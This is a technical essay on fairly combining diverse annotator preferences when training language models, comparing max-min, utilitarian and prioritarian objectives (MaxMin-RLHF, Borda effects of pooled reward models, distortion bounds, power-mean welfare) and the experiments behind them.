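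The result is an argument against fitting one reward model to pooled choices. It does not show that taking the minimum is better than other ways of combining separate reward models, so a developer could accept the theorem, fit a reward model for each group and maximise their average. The max-min objective also does not eliminate the gap. By the exact formula, a group's gap is zero only if the trained policy equals that group's best policy, so whenever two groups' best policies differ, any single policy leaves at least one of them with a gap.

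### Learning the groups and training the policy

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group. Fitting these models is straightforward if the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues note that this information is often missing, so they infer the groups from the annotators' choices with a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

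1. **Assignment.** For each annotator and each reward model, the algorithm multiplies together the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's choices. It assigns the annotator to the group whose model gives the highest product.
2. **Refitting.** The algorithm updates each group's reward model using only the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The algorithm repeats the steps until it meets a stopping condition, such as the assignments no longer changing.

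The procedure does not require group labels, but it does need a record of which choices came from the same person. It uses "hard" assignment, which places each annotator entirely in one group. If someone's choices fit two groups almost equally well, all of that person's data still goes to one group's reward model. A softer version would give each annotator a probability of belonging to each group.

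The second algorithm trains the policy. At each round, it estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, less the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update. In simplified form, with $u_{\min}$ for the worst-off group and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

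$$\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t+\alpha\,\nabla_\pi\big(R_{u_{\min}}(\pi_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The algorithm can ignore the other groups at each step because a small change to the policy affects the minimum only through the group that is currently lowest. Once that group overtakes another, the next update targets the new lowest group.

In the example with responses A, B and C, updates for the minority favour B most, updates for the majority favour A most, and both favour C second. Each group's updates largely undo the rise in probability of the other group's favourite. C is worth more to the two groups together than A or B, so its probability rises over equal numbers of updates for each group.

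To find the worst-off group, the algorithm compares the outputs of reward models that it fitted separately. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices its model predicts, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

Chakraborty and colleagues also do not prove how much data the method needs. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) find that, for reward models that are linear in their features, using the max-min objective instead of the ordinary one requires extra comparisons on the order of $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between groups in a statistic that identifies the one with the lowest reward. Halving the gap multiplies this term by sixteen. Groups that are nearly tied therefore take many comparisons to tell apart, although confusing them may also do little harm.

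### The same rule as protection against an uncertain population

The first version of the paper also derives the objective from distributionally robust optimisation, a problem unrelated to justice. A decision-maker does not know which probability distribution is correct and chooses the option that does best under the worst distribution in a set. In the group version, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2020, the set contains every possible mixture of known groups.

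For a language model, each mixture is a set of group weights. The developer imagines that the least favourable weights will apply to whatever policy comes out of training. For a fixed policy, the weighted average $\sum_u w_u R_u(\pi)$ is lowest when all the weight is on the group with the lowest reward, so

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w}\;\sum_u w_u R_u(\pi)\;=\;\max_\pi\;\min_u\; R_u(\pi).$$

Subtracting the KL penalty from both sides doesn't affect the result. The max-min objective is therefore also the right choice for a developer who cares only about average satisfaction but has no idea who will use the model, so even someone who rejects Rawls could accept it.

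The argument depends on how little the developer knows about who will use the model. In the running example, if the developer is sure the minority will be between 10% and 30% of users, A averages at least 0.7, against 0.6 for C, and is the safer choice. If the minority could be as much as 50%, A could average as little as 0.5, and C is safer. Full max-min allows for every user belonging to the worst-off group. A company with records of its users can usually rule that out, but a developer that releases a model for anyone to download may know much less.

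The objective is linear in the group weights and concave in the policy, so by a standard minimax theorem the max-min policy is also the best policy for some fixed set of weights. In the example, C has the highest weighted average whenever the majority's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Max-min training therefore gives the same result as average training would if the majority were about half of the population instead of 80%. With small training steps, each group's share of the updates acts as its fixed weight.

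### Film reviews and simulated annotators

The smaller of the two experiments uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority of 80% that prefers the more positive review, as judged by an automatic sentiment classifier, and a minority of 20% that always prefers the shorter one. Training on a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

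The two groups in this experiment hardly conflict, because the majority is almost indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment. A short positive review therefore satisfies both. The result shows that pooled training can neglect a minority even when serving it would barely hurt the majority. The experiment does not test what happens when one group can gain only if the other loses. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with different group sizes and found that even MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when that group made up less than about 20% of the data.

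The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following written instructions to prefer one kind of response. In the first pair, one group preferred answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly, funny answers and unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

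By the fourth round, the grouping algorithm had put every simulated user in the correct group. The task was easy, however, because the algorithm was given the number of groups (two) and every user in a group followed the same instruction. Real people's preferences overlap between groups and vary within them.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared MaxMin-RLHF with ordinary training on a single reward model. They had found that a single reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately as the minority's share of the data shrinks. To see whether the trained policy has the same problem, they generated answers to 50 prompts and had GPT-4 compare them with the original Tulu2-7B's answers, according to each group's preference. A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the original model. Where the ratio is uneven, the second group in each pair is the minority.

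| Group | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 2:1 | Single reward, 6:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 54.81 | 55.11 |
| Expert | 60.00 | 51.97 | 44.00 | 48.00 | 45.08 |
| Concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 55.55 | 52.14 | 53.96 |
| Informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 51.72 | 49.40 | 45.98 |
| Friendly | 57.78 | 55.85 | 55.56 | 58.06 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 48.89 | 46.67 | 45.00 |

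With a 10:1 ratio, single-reward training leaves all three minorities worse off than the original model did, with win rates of 45% to 46%. Under MaxMin-RLHF their win rates are 56% to 60%, and the majorities do about as well as before. Chakraborty and colleagues report an improvement of over 33% for minority groups. That figure matches the relative gain in the most favourable case, the expert group at 10:1, where the win rate rises by about 15 percentage points, from 45.08% to 60.00%. The average gain across the three minorities at 10:1 is about 12 points.

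Fifty prompts are too few to measure such differences precisely. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is $\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/50}$, or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 10 points, so no single minority's gain is conclusive. (These figures are approximate, since some of the reported percentages are impossible with exactly 50 comparisons.) All three minorities gained, and if their gains were independent, the average gain would be about twice its standard error. But the same prompts and judge probably influenced all three gains, so they are not fully independent.

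The 1:1 column is a fairer comparison than the last three, where the single-reward models had skewed data but the max-min model seems to have had balanced data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the grouping algorithm's training data as an even mix of 60 users, and they report only one max-min result for each group, whatever the ratio for ordinary training. In the 1:1 column, MaxMin-RLHF does better for all six groups, but by an average of only 3 points. The expert group's gain of 8 points is less than one standard error, and the other gains are well within sampling error.

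Even a much larger test of this kind would not show that maximising the lowest reward causes the improvement. MaxMin-RLHF differs from ordinary training both in doing this and in using separate reward models. The tables contain no model trained on the average of separate reward models, so we can't tell how much each change contributes. With only two groups, giving each equal weight might achieve much of the improvement.

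It is also unclear how one policy satisfies groups with opposite tastes. An answer that only a specialist can follow cannot also suit a primary-school pupil, yet the max-min model beats the original by both standards. It may write simply for some prompts and technically for others, which would raise both groups' averages while failing one group on each prompt. It may also write better answers in general, and GPT-4 may reward this under either instruction. Win rates averaged over prompts cannot distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 was both the annotator and the judge, so the experiment measures how well training captured GPT-4's idea of each preference, not how satisfied real people would be.

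### Uptake in later research

Other researchers adopted the objective quickly. By September 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues called it the "de-facto framework" for handling diverse preferences fairly, citing work by Ramesh and colleagues in 2024 and Son and colleagues in 2025. Their own method keeps the max-min objective but changes how the reward models are trained. It learns features from everybody's choices and then a set of weights on those features for each group, instead of fitting each group's model separately. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF.

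Later theory treats max-min as one of a larger family of rules. *Projection Optimization* (2025) sets a target region for the groups' rewards and trains the policy to come as close to it as possible. A parameter $p$ determines the region's shape, and taking $p$ to minus infinity recovers the max-min rule. The paper proves that if the target level is close to the highest achievable minimum, the trained policy's minimum will be too. With a well-chosen target, a developer can therefore get close to the max-min solution without switching the training focus each time a different group becomes worst off.

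The most common practical complaints are that training is unstable and takes a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining preferences after training that takes less computation, attributes the instability to balancing competing objectives, and the heavy computation to fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning on them. Each group needs its own reward model, so protecting many small groups takes more computation and leaves less data for fitting each model.

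## The case for maximising the average

The max-min objective can favour a tiny gain for a few people over a large gain for most. Utilitarians think a sound principle should not do that. They judge an option by the total welfare it brings, counting everybody's welfare equally, and in a population of fixed size the option with the highest total also has the highest average. The economist John Harsanyi defended this view with a theorem in 1955 and with his own version of the veil of ignorance, which predated Rawls's. In his 1975 review of *A Theory of Justice*, he attacked the maximin rule.

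### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem has three premises.

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes to that person.
2. The social ranking of options satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two options, the social ranking is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

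Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the theorem as a reason to measure social welfare by a weighted sum. Under these premises, the social value of an option $x$ must be, up to a constant,

$$W(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

A lottery with an even chance of two options shows why. Each person's utility for the lottery is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and the lottery's social value is halfway between the options' social values. Other probabilities give weighted averages in the same way. By Pareto indifference, social value depends only on the list of individual utilities, and a function of those utilities that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum.

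The theorem does not determine the weights. They are positive if an option counts as better whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and equal if the ranking also treats people alike and their utilities share a common scale. Each group's weight is then its share of the population, as in the average objective.

A Rawlsian can reject the second premise. Suppose two groups are equally large, response A gives them utilities of (1, 0) and response B gives them (0, 1). If A and B are equally good, the premise implies that a coin flip between them is just as good. The max-min objective ranks the flip higher, because it raises the minimum expected utility from 0 to 0.5. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967, arguing that a flip gives each side a fair chance. The objection is stronger for a language model, because over many prompts a random mixture gives both groups good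 answers half the time. A utilitarian can reply that if people benefit from such sharing, their utilities should already include the benefit.

Rawls also objected to how Harsanyi measures utility. Harsanyi infers utilities from choices between gambles, and Rawls thought these choices mainly reveal how much people like gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that they reveal how much people care about outcomes. On his account, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 does so because $1,000 matters to him at least a thousand times as much as $5. Either way, the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, because developers fit them to choices between answers rather than gambles. It supports averaging rewards only if they are proportional to the utilities it describes.

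### An equal chance of being anyone

In Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, a person compares two societies as though he had an equal chance, $1/n$, of becoming any of the $n$ members of each, with that member's position and tastes. If he maximises expected utility, he values a society at its average utility, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$. The equal chances can represent ignorance about his future position, or the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight.

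Rawls agreed that equal probabilities are reasonable if the parties use probabilities at all, but he objected to using any without evidence. Harsanyi replied with the example of a free bet that pays $100 either if a candidate wins the next election or if the candidate loses, and you choose which. Whichever you choose, you act as if you judged that result at least as likely as the other. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. That person would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, however small the chance that the plane to Chicago crashes.

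This reply works against a defence of max-min based on caution, but Rawls's case from reciprocity does not depend on how the parties handle uncertainty. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people often mistake the disagreement for a technical one about decision theory. On his account, Rawls's set-up models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's models an impersonal standpoint that adds up everyone's utilities. The bet cannot settle which of these ideals is right.

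### A large loss for a tiny gain

Harsanyi also used examples to argue against the difference principle. In one, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one of them. The first patient is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. The difference principle gives the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, although the first would gain far more.

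Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. Harsanyi found this argument forced, because a patient who goes without a drug has not been used for anyone's benefit. If that did count as using him, denying one patient a cure to give another a smaller benefit would be worse. Rawls also replied that maximin is a principle for large-scale institutions and not for doctors. Harsanyi answered that the same choice arises when a country divides its medical budget among hundreds of thousands of patients. His example shows that the number of people affected makes no difference by itself, though Rawls could still limit his principle to a certain kind of institution.

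A clearer example for language models uses two responses and the same 80% majority and 20% minority as before. Response C gives both groups a reward of 0.6, while response D gives the majority 0.9 and the minority 0.59. If these are the only options, the max-min objective selects C. Compared with D, each member of the majority loses 0.3 for each member of the minority to gain 0.01, and the average falls from 0.838 to 0.6. Someone behind the veil who maximised expected reward would choose C only if they thought their chance of being in the minority was above about 97%.

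The case is hard to dismiss because each person in the majority has thirty times as much at stake as each person in the minority, and the majority is four times as large, so D does not win by adding up trivial benefits to many people.

A Rawlsian may say that the choice is artificial, since a developer could nearly always pass some of the majority's gain on to the minority. Suppose response B, worth (0, 1), is also available. Giving B 2.4% of the time and D otherwise yields about (0.88, 0.60), which leaves the minority as well off as under C and the majority much better off. The max-min objective would instead give B about 24% of the time, so that both groups had 0.69. Having more options therefore makes the result less extreme, but compared with the first mixture, the majority still loses 0.19 per person while the minority gains 0.09.

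Another reply is that 0.6 might be the least that anyone can accept, so that 0.59 is intolerable. But then the reward scale is wrong, because a fall from tolerable to intolerable should be a large drop in reward. If the scale is right, the minority hardly notices a drop from 0.6 to 0.59.

The Rawlsian can also appeal to reciprocity. Starting from equality at C, the move to D benefits the majority and makes the minority slightly worse off, which Rawls's terms of cooperation forbid. This is consistent, but it is hard to believe that people would stop cooperating over a loss of 0.01. Finally, the Rawlsian can reply that the example does not apply to Rawls's own theory, which measures advantage by primary goods. But in that case the theory does not support the max-min objective either.

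None of these replies makes C a good choice on the stated numbers. But averaging also has a difficult case. If the majority is 99% of the population, a response worth (0.61, 0) has a higher average than C, so maximising the average would take 0.6 from one person in a hundred to give everybody else 0.01. Harsanyi conceded that maximin can be a useful approximation in work on taxes and incomes, because it needs less detailed comparisons between people.

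### Standard training does not maximise the average

These arguments may seem to support pooled training, but it averages people's choices and not their rewards.

The college-admissions chatbot of Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose 80% of students prefer an answer that omits the Pell Grant by a reward gap of 1, and 20% prefer an answer that mentions it by a gap of 5. Mentioning the grant raises average reward by $0.2\times 5-0.8\times 1=0.2$. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, 59% of pooled choices favour omitting it. If the minority's gap were 50, the 59% would barely change, because those students already choose the answer that mentions the grant almost every time.

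Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward model instead ranks responses by their Borda score. Beyond unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model, their proof assumes uniformly random pairs of responses and a small penalty on large rewards, so that the best fit is unique. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$, and let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward. At the best fit, every response $a$ satisfies

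$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)+c\,\hat r(a),\qquad c>0.$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every response, so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when its left-hand side is larger. The left-hand side divided by the number of responses is the Borda score.

If people always choose the response they prefer, the Borda score replaces each person's reward for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking. A response that someone ranks above 90% of the others contributes about 0.9, whether it is slightly or vastly better. The result also depends on which other responses are in the comparisons. Suppose 60% of people value three responses X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. X has the highest average, 0.76 against 0.54 for Y, and most people like it best. But Y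 wins 70% of its comparisons on average and X wins 60%, because everybody ranks Y above Z. If Z were removed, X would come first, with 60% of people preferring it to Y.

Losing information about how strongly people hold their preferences is sometimes acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument cannot use that defence, because strong preferences count in full under his principle.

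### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility a training method achieves, in the worst case over populations. They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1, there is one prompt, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. Each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same precision $b$ (their $\beta$), so they prefer a response with utility $u$ to one with utility $v$ with probability $\sigma(b(u-v))$.

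If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

| Precision $b$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average that this secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

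The limit exists because populations with different best responses can produce identical comparison data. The problem is worse when people choose more consistently. When $b$ is small, the chance of choosing a response is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{b}{4}(u-v)$, so averaging choices is close to averaging utility gaps. When $b$ is large, people choose the better response almost every time, so we can no longer tell from their choices how much better it is.

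One method reaches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in pairwise comparisons, on average over the population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the proof. For utilities between 0 and 1,

$$2\sigma\big(b(u-v)\big)-1\;\le\;2b\Big(\tfrac14\,u-\ell\,v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(b)-\tfrac12}{b}.$$

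The left-hand side is the chance that a response worth $u$ beats one worth $v$, minus the chance that it loses. Let $u$ come from the Nash policy and $v$ from the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over people and responses, the left-hand side is at least zero, because no policy beats the Nash policy. So a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the highest average. The highest average is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, which matches the limit above.

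Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Gölz and colleagues show that without a limit on the distance from the reference policy, its distortion is at least about $b$ for large $b$, which is twice the minimum, and at most of order $b^2$. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $b$, and it has no bound if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion in their model.

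These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group got roughly 78% of the welfare that the best single policy for it would have given. Coffee ratings are only weak evidence about chatbots, and the experiment compares each group's welfare with what it would get under its own best policy, not under the best policy for the whole population.

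### Where training stops

Wojtowicz and colleagues explain why more training on the same data does not fix the problem. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. They then ask how average welfare would change if one person's choices on one question counted slightly more in training. The change is the difference between the person's choice probability and the model's, multiplied by how much average welfare depends on that question.

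In the Pell Grant example, the pooled model leaves the grant out with probability 0.59, the majority with probability 0.73 and the minority with probability 0.01. Giving a majority student slightly more weight lowers average welfare at a rate of 0.029, while giving a minority student slightly more weight raises it at a rate of 0.116. The average of these effects, weighted by the groups' shares, is zero, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is always true when pooled training has converged. If the weights on the data maximised average welfare, the effect would be zero for every source with any weight, not just on average.

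They also show that the pooled model affects people's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. This result requires that the questions in use match those in training and that the model reproduces the fitted choice probabilities. In practice, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF pushes the model further towards high-scoring answers. When annotators choose consistently, the loss from following random people has no upper limit. The worst case is a small group with intense preferences and a majority that mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not generally find this pattern in four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

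A developer who wants to maximise average utility therefore has to change the usual method, starting with the data. If the same person compared each pair of responses many times, the developer could infer how strong that person's preferences are. More realistically, the developer can fit separate reward models and use the average objective. In a small simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, separate models predicted 68% of choices, against 47% for the pooled model. Reweighting the pooled data can also work. In the Pell Grant example, counting the majority's choices as 61% of the data instead of 80% gives the correct average reward gap, but the developer must already know how strong the preferences are to calculate that weight. Measuring strength also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, annotators always gain by overstating their preferences when intensity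 affects the result, but gain nothing when only the direction of each choice counts.

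## The case for extra weight on the worst-off, but not all of it

Maximising the average can mean taking 0.6 from one person in a hundred to give everybody else 0.01, and maximising the minimum can mean taking 0.3 from each member of a large majority to give each member of a small minority 0.01. Prioritarians reject both results, holding that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is, but that a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh it. For a language model, this view supports an objective that gives extra weight to the least-satisfied group but still counts the other groups' losses.

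### Why a gain to the worse-off should count for more

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) explains the view with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, even if the healthy child would gain more from the move.

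A utilitarian considers only the size of the benefits and chooses the suburb. Parfit points out that people who choose the city may do so because they want the children to be more equal, or because they think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, regardless of how others are doing. Prioritarians accept only the second reason. The levelling-down objection therefore does not apply to them, because they see nothing good in lowering the better-off group's reward when nobody gains.

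Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, applies the priority to welfare itself, so an equal gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This also distinguishes the view from the familiar point that a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, which utilitarians already accept because the poor person gets more welfare from the pound.

A prioritarian maximises $\sum_i f(u_i)$, where $f$ rises with welfare but rises more slowly at higher levels. Suppose $f$ is the square root. Raising one person from 0.04 to 0.16 adds 0.2 to the total, while raising another from 0.64 to 0.81 adds only 0.1. The worse-off person's gain counts for twice as much although it is smaller. Hammond equity, the condition that leads to leximin, applies regardless of the size of the gains and losses, so prioritarians reject it. They accept the weaker Pigou-Dalton condition,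 under which moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one counts as an improvement if it does not reverse their positions.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a prioritarian must also give up one of the theorem's premises. One version of the view applies $f$ to each person's expected welfare. It can rank a coin flip between two equally good options above either option, which conflicts with expected utility for society. Another version applies $f$ to the final outcomes and then takes the expectation, which can favor an option that is worse in expectation for everyone. Suppose one person can have a welfare of 0.48 for certain or an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1. The gamble is better for that person on average (0.5), but the square-root rule applied to outcomes selects the certain option (0.69 against 0.63), even though nobody else is affected. Michael Otsuka and Alex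 Voorhoeve raised an objection of this kind in 2009.

The objection is weaker against the formulas below, which apply priority to each group's expected reward $R_u$ rather than to single outcomes. But they still conflict with Harsanyi's premise about society, so a utilitarian who accepts that premise has a reason to reject them.

The philosopher David McCarthy defends the idea that benefits to the worse-off matter more, but argues that the full priority view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. One conceptual difficulty is that a prioritarian who adds up square roots of welfare makes the same choices as a utilitarian who measures welfare by those square roots. The two views differ only if there is an independent way to measure gains in welfare. A reward model provides numbers, but we cannot tell from them whether extra weight for the worse-off corrects the measurement or expresses a moral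 priority.

### Formulas between the average and the minimum

The best-known family of intermediate rules is the power mean, which economists associate with Anthony Atkinson's work on inequality. With $\eta_u$ for group $u$'s share of the population and positive rewards, it is

$$W_\alpha=\Big(\sum_u \eta_u R_u^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1),\qquad W_1=\prod_u R_u^{\,\eta_u}.$$

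The parameter $\alpha$ sets the aversion to inequality. The formula gives the average at $\alpha=0$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At $\alpha=1$ it becomes Nash welfare, a product of the rewards. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use the version with equal weight for each person. They cite a result that any welfare function satisfying six desirable axioms belongs to this family.

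In the running example, response A gives the 80% majority 1 and the 20% minority 0, and response C gives both 0.6. Without a KL penalty, each rule selects a mixture of A and C:

| $\alpha$ | Share of C in the mixture | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
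| 2 | 72% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| No limit (max-min) | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Nash welfare is highest with an equal mix of A and C. Moving from A towards C lowers the reward of each member of the majority by 0.4 for every 0.6 that each member of the minority gains, and the majority is four times as large. The move is worthwhile only if a unit of reward counts at least $\frac{0.8\times 0.4}{0.2\times 0.6}=2.67$ times as much for a member of the minority. Under Nash welfare, the value of an extra unit is proportional to $1/R_u$, so the best mix is the one where the majority's reward is 2.67 times the minority's, at 0.8 and 0.3.

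Switching from the mixture to A would raise the majority's reward by 25% and cut the minority's by 100%, and these changes cancel out when weighted by population. Switching from the mixture to any other policy never makes the weighted sum of percentage changes positive, which is why engineers who allocate network capacity call the same rule proportional fairness.

Unlike max-min, this formula takes group size into account. If it weighted the two groups equally, Nash welfare would select C, as max-min does. As with leximin, the result depends on whether the units are groups or people.

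The power mean also gives the more plausible answer in both of the hard cases that opened this section if $\alpha$ is between about 0.4 and 97. Maximizing it takes 0.6 from one person in a hundred only if $\alpha$ is below that range. It ranks 0.6 for both groups above 0.9 for the majority and 0.59 for the minority only if $\alpha$ is above that range.

Another family, the generalised Gini function, sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives each position a fixed weight:

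$$G_w=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_{(i)},\qquad R_{(1)}\le R_{(2)}\le\dots\le R_{(n)},\quad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n .$$

Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives max-min. Siddique and colleagues, who take the function from John Weymark's 1981 work, require the weights to fall strictly from each position to the next, starting from the lowest, so that moving reward to someone worse off always counts as an improvement. In the running example, the function switches from A to C all at once, unlike the power mean. If its units are people, it selects C when the worst-off fifth have more than 40% of the total weight, and A when they have less. The ordinary Gini coefficient's weights give them 36%, so they select A.

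A soft minimum uses exponentials instead. Park and colleagues proposed a form of it for RLHF in 2024, with equal weight for each person. With population shares, and $\kappa>0$ for how strongly it favours low rewards, it is

$$S_\kappa=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_u \eta_u\,e^{-\kappa R_u}.$$

It approaches the average as $\kappa$ approaches zero and the minimum as $\kappa$ grows. In the example, $\kappa=2$ gives rewards of about (0.80, 0.31), very close to those under Nash welfare.

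The soft minimum depends on the gap between the groups' rewards, while the power mean depends on their ratio. Adding 1 to every reward therefore leaves the soft minimum's choice unchanged, but makes Nash welfare select A, because 2 and 1 are closer in ratio than 1 and 0. Doubling every reward leaves the power mean's choice unchanged, but makes the soft minimum favour the minority more. Bradley-Terry choices determine only differences between rewards, so a developer who uses Nash welfare has to decide separately what counts as zero. The group's reward under the reference policy is a natural candidate, but the formula then fails if training leaves any group below that level.

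### Ranking consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the choice of welfare function affects how satisfied people are. They wanted a language model to write statements that a small group of people with differing political opinions could endorse. They generated and filtered a set of 2,922 questions from 152 handwritten ones, such as whether to renationalise the railways. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and divided them into 746 groups.

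Each participant wrote a short opinion on a question. A version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, then generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. A reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. A welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each candidate, and participants rated the highest-scoring one on a seven-point scale. The welfare function therefore selected among finished statements and did not directly train the model that wrote them.

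Groups preferred the main system's statements to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70% of the time. In groups of four, participants also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. Participants disagreed on the question at the start of about half of the rounds. In 41% of these rounds, everybody agreed at least somewhat with at least one of the system's statements. The system selected statements by the average, but it also beat the alternatives on the agreement of the least satisfied member.

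In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared choosing statements by average predicted agreement with choosing them by Nash welfare or the minimum. They found no reliable difference in the group's mean or lowest agreement. They suggest that the statements with the highest predicted average already reflected minority views, and conclude that these results don't establish that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour.

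The set-up made the functions unlikely to give different results. All 16 candidates came from a model that was given everyone's opinion and trained on well-rated consensus statements, so few were likely to please most of the group at one person's expense. In a group of four, one dissenter also makes up a quarter of the average. A minority of 2% among a chatbot's users has far less influence on an average, so the null result is weak evidence about that case.

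In this experiment, leaving out some participants' opinions had a larger and clearer effect than changing how the system combined the predicted ratings. When the model wrote a statement without those opinions, the excluded participants' agreement with it was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than the included participants' agreement (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' ratings of the writing quality hardly differed.

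### A weighted mix of average and worst-group loss

A simpler compromise takes part of the average and part of the minimum. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt DPO so that it minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. They acknowledge that this may be "overly conservative" and hurt average performance, so they also propose

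$$\mathcal L_\chi(\pi)=(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi)+\chi\,\max_g L_g(\pi),$$

where $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons and the $\mu_g$ are weights that the developer chooses. Setting $\chi=0$ gives the weighted average, and $\chi=1$ gives the worst-group objective.

Ramesh and colleagues show that the developer in effect fixes a share $1-\chi$ of the total weight in advance, and only the remaining share $\chi$ moves to the group with the highest loss. Each group $g$ therefore keeps a weight of at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$, so its interests still count even when another group is worse off.

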